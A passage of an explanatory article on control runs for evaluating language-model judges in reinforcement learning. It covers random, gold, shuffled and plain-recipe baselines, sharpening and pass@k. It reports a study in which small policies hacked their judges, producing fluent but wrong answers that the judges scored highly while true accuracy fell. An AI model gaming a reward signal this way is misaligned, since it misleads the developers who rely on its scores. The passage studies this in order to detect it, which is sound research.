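The explanations are compatible, because clipping could be how random rewards strengthen the use of code, the recall of memorised answers or an unused ability. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards sometimes helped on newly generated problems.

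### Subtracting what random rewards achieve

A developer can use the random-reward run without knowing why it works. If it has the same starting checkpoint, prompts, algorithm and number of steps as the judge run, it measures the gain that doesn't depend on the verdicts. The share of the gold gain recovered can then start from the random run instead of the untuned model:

$$\frac{\text{score with judge rewards} - \text{score with random rewards}}{\text{score with gold rewards} - \text{score with random rewards}}$$

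A model might score 50% untuned, 57% with random rewards, 62% with the judge and 65% with gold rewards. The judge recovers 12 of the 15 points that gold rewards add to the untuned model, or 80%. Measured from the random run, it recovers 5 of 8 points, or 63%, and only this figure measures what the judge's verdicts contributed.

Random rewards can also lower a model's score. If they had lowered it from 50% to 46% and training with the judge had raised it to 52%, the judge-trained model would beat the control by 6 points but the untuned model by only 2. The report therefore still needs to include the comparison with the untuned model. The control also needs several seeds, with the average as its result, because one random run can gain dozens of points while most gain almost nothing.

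Another check, which requires no extra training, is to compare which problems improve in each run. On LiveMathBench, where there was no sign of leakage, Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement after training, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. If a judge's rewards improve the same problems as random rewards do, the judge probably didn't cause the gain.

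### Twelve policies and judges with a gold-reward control

A gold-reward run instead tests whether the model could have learned the task at all with this recipe. Wang (2026) shows why this matters in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K school mathematics problems. Both had already been fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions, so the untuned base models here are those fine-tuned checkpoints.

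Wang used eight language models as judges. Each was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "Yes". Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four seeds each, and measured accuracy with greedy decoding on 200 held-out problems. The table shows seven of the pairs and the two gold-reward controls.

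| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Held-out answers that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5B | Gold labels | 33% | 32% | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% → 99% |
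| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Gold labels | 61% | 65% | – |

The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Even at the best checkpoint of each pair, the gain averaged over seeds never exceeded 3.7 points, about one standard error. The wrong solutions they accepted were fluent. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found 8 and 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82.

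The gold runs help show whether a judge is to blame for a poor result. Wang measured those runs more precisely, on 500 problems. Gold rewards raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. For the 0.5B policy, the gain was 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. Because the smaller policy didn't detectably improve even with perfect rewards, its flat result with the 7B judge is no evidence against that judge. Its fall to 2% with the OLMo judge does count against that judge, because gold rewards caused no such fall.

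The training recipe could improve the 1.5B policy, but judge rewards did not. The evidence is strongest for the weaker judges, where accuracy fell by well over ten points. With the 7B judge, accuracy was about four points from the gold run's on 200 problems. That gap may be noise, because the standard error of each accuracy is more than three points.

Wang tested several judges on each policy, and one comparison went against the common belief that a judge is exploited sooner when it is less capable relative to the policy. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a larger gap in the judge's favour than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, but it reached the same degree of exploitation after about 17 steps instead of 45. Judges with a higher AUC before training, meaning they ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, were exploited less deeply in the end. With only 12 pairs, Wang couldn't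 statistically separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap.

The study is limited to small models, one task and judges that gave no reasoning. Wang designed each stage and approved a written specification before the runs for that stage began, but added the analysis of held-out accuracy later. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the specifications from Wang's designs, ran all the computations and drafted the paper, and Wang checked the results.

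### Sharpening

The training logs in Wang's study gave a more flattering picture. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. These answers came from sampling at temperature 1, whereas the held-out test used greedy decoding. To compare like with like, Wang tested checkpoints from step 50 both ways on the same 200 problems. With the 3B judge, the results were:

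| Policy | Decoding | Before training | After 50 steps | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Temperature 1 | 15% | 28% | +13 (9 to 17) |
| 0.5B | Greedy | 31% | 31% | 0 (−5 to 6) |
| 1.5B | Temperature 1 | 34% | 57% | +23 (19 to 27) |
| 1.5B | Greedy | 58% | 62% | +4 (−2 to 9) |

Sharpening concentrates the policy's samples on the answers it already gave most often, so sampled accuracy rises towards greedy accuracy without exceeding it.

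Suppose a model is tested on two problems. On the first, the right answer is the most common, with 40% of the samples. On the second, a wrong answer has 40% and the right one has 35%. Average sampled accuracy is 37.5%, and greedy decoding, if it returns the most common answer, solves only the first problem. If training then concentrates the samples so that the most common answer has 62% on both problems and the right answer on the second has 32%, sampled accuracy rises to 47%, but greedy decoding still solves only the first problem.

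A developer could have obtained most of such a gain by lowering the temperature, without a judge or any training. The gold-reward runs showed the same pattern after 50 steps, so sharpening doesn't prove that a judge is bad. In those runs, the 1.5B policy's greedy accuracy had clearly risen only by step 150. With the 3B judge, sharpening didn't explain the whole gain, because the 1.5B policy's sampled accuracy rose from 12% to 22% on problems that greedy decoding got wrong.

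In this test, the starting checkpoints had greedy accuracies of 31% and 58% instead of the 33% and 61% recorded earlier, and Wang did not find the cause. This discrepancy doesn't affect the gains in the table, because Wang measured both checkpoints in the same test.

### Does the tuned model solve anything new?

Greedy accuracy depends on one answer per problem, while pass@k with a large k shows whether the model can produce the right answer in any of many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that tuned models score higher than their base models when k is small but lower when k is large.

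This can happen when training makes some problems easy for the model but leaves it unable to solve others. For example, an untuned model might solve each of 100 problems 10% of the time, while the tuned model solves 40 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 60.

| Attempts per problem | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 40% |
| 32 | 97% | 40% |

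The tuned model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the untuned model is better for someone who can reliably check 32 answers, as with formal proofs.

In Wang's tests with the 3B judge, pass@4 rose by 10 and 20 points. An increase in pass@4 is weak evidence that a model has learned to solve new problems, because sharpening alone raises pass@k when k is small. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 33% to 67% per sample, its pass@4 rises from 80% to 99%. At k = 64, pass@k would be almost 100% in both cases.

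At very large values of k, lucky guesses inflate pass@k. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and on that measure the tuned models kept an advantage. That measure needs a grader for the reasoning, which brings back the problem of imperfect graders. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier runs had been too short. After much longer training, their model solved some tasks on which its base model failed in every attempt.

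The more recent *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the stage before reinforcement learning also matters. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When they fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions before applying GRPO, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly.

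Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from the worked solutions most of what it could have discovered on the same questions, so reinforcement learning could only refine it. If so, sharpening results from the usual order of training, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their evidence has gaps. A k of 32 is small for a claim about the limits of a model. They also tested the untuned checkpoints with eight solved examples in the prompt and the tuned ones with none, and for some early checkpoints they reported only the seeds on which training worked. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective unless the pretraining data contained more mathematics.

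Pass@k helps describe the gain from training on a judge's verdicts more than it helps explain it. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k does not, the verdicts may have taught the model which of its existing answers to prefer. Random rewards can produce the same pattern, so the result still needs a control.

### The plain recipe

A training recipe with a new component, such as an improved judge or a method for selecting training data, should also be compared with the same recipe without that component. Beating the untuned model doesn't show that the component works, because the rest of the recipe may account for the whole gain.

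Liang and colleagues tested ways of choosing and weighting training data. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 10.87 to 21.12 over 12 seeds, a gain of 10.25 points. One of the weighting methods reached 18.66. A developer who compared it only with the untuned model could have reported a gain of 7.8 points, even though the method scored 2.5 points lower than ordinary GRPO. The best method reached 21.98, less than a point above ordinary GRPO, and no single method was best on every model.

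In their main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, none of the data selectors clearly improved on ordinary GRPO, but these null results varied in precision. For one method, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +0.6 points, which excludes any sizeable benefit in that setting. For another, it ran from −3.3 to +1.6 points, so a useful gain remains possible. One selector had the highest average after three seeds but fell below ordinary GRPO after twelve.

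A new training recipe has to be compared with the plain recipe run in the same set of experiments. Liang and colleagues used equal sampling of mathematics, logic and science as the control in two sets of experiments, and it averaged 49.77 in one and 49.00 in the other. Three methods that adapted the mixture scored between 49.16 and 49.61, above the 49.00 control from their own set but below the 49.77 control from the other.

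A control run for a new judge would use the plain recipe with the old judge, for example a rule checker. This run also deserves careful tuning. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Limozin and colleagues, which found that several methods combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning had looked good against fine-tuning baselines that were too weak, and that a correctly implemented standard pipeline could match or beat them.

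### Learning from the judge's own answers

If the judge is a strong language model, it can usually write answers too, so a developer could skip the grading and fine-tune the policy on the judge's answers.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues made this comparison in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). In common recipes, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for initial fine-tuning, and the stronger GPT-4 then acted as the judge for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned checkpoint, but fine-tuning alone on answers written by GPT-4 did better than the full two-stage recipe. The researchers attributed nearly all of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning to the use of a weaker model to write the fine-tuning answers.

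The gain over the starting checkpoint was real, but the judge model could have provided it more simply by writing answers itself. A comparison with the judge's own answers isn't possible for unit tests or answer checkers, which can't write any, and it is less useful when a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them.

The result may also depend on how many worked solutions are available. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on pass@1 when each problem had one worked solution, but fine-tuning alone was better on pass@8 and pass@32 when each had about 23. A fair comparison would let the judge model write as many tokens as it would have used for grading.

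### Choosing the controls

Two further controls break the link between the judge's scores and the answers while leaving more of the original run intact. One shuffles the scores within each group of answers. In the treasure example from the introduction, the judge gave two of eight answers a 1 and the rest a 0. The control gives the two 1s to random answers, so two advantages are still +1.73 and six are −0.58. Scoring each answer by coin toss would usually produce a different mix. Shuffling also keeps the judge's information about which prompts are too easy or too hard, because a group with equal scores still produces no update.

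The other control, for developers who fine-tune on the answers the judge accepts, trains on the model's own answers without the judge's filter. If the judge accepted 500 of 1,000 answers, the control uses a random 500 of the 1,000, with the same number from each prompt as in the accepted set. Otherwise the accepted set would contain more easy problems than the control, and the difference in results could come from the problems instead of the judge's verdicts.

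Few developers can run every control. Random and gold rewards are the most informative pair for a new judge, since they show what the run achieves when the reward carries no information about correctness and when it carries complete information. Each of the other controls tests a particular explanation for the gain and is worth adding when the claim depends on that explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation | How to read the result |
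|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Training raises the score whatever the reward | The lead over this run is what the verdicts contributed. If random rewards do damage, the untuned model is the stricter comparison. |
| Format-only reward | The model only learned to finish its answers and put them in the right place | If the judge run does no better, there is no evidence that it taught more than format. |
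| Shuffled scores | The spread of the scores or the choice of prompts produced the gain | If the judge run leads, it mattered which answers got the high scores. |
| Unfiltered self-training | Fine-tuning on the model's own answers is enough | The lead of the filtered run is the benefit of filtering. |
| Gold reward | The recipe can't teach this model the task in the time allowed | If gold rewards don't help either, a flat judge run is no evidence against the judge. If they do, the gap is the cost of the judge's errors. |
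| Plain recipe | The established parts of the recipe produced the gain | Only the difference from this run counts in favour of the new component. |
| Second model family | The gain depends on habits or memories of one model | If only one family gains, the claim covers that family. The gold run shows whether the other could learn the task. |
| Post-cutoff test | The model recalled test problems from its training data | If the gain disappears on new problems of similar difficulty, contamination is likely. If they are harder, the result is ambiguous. |
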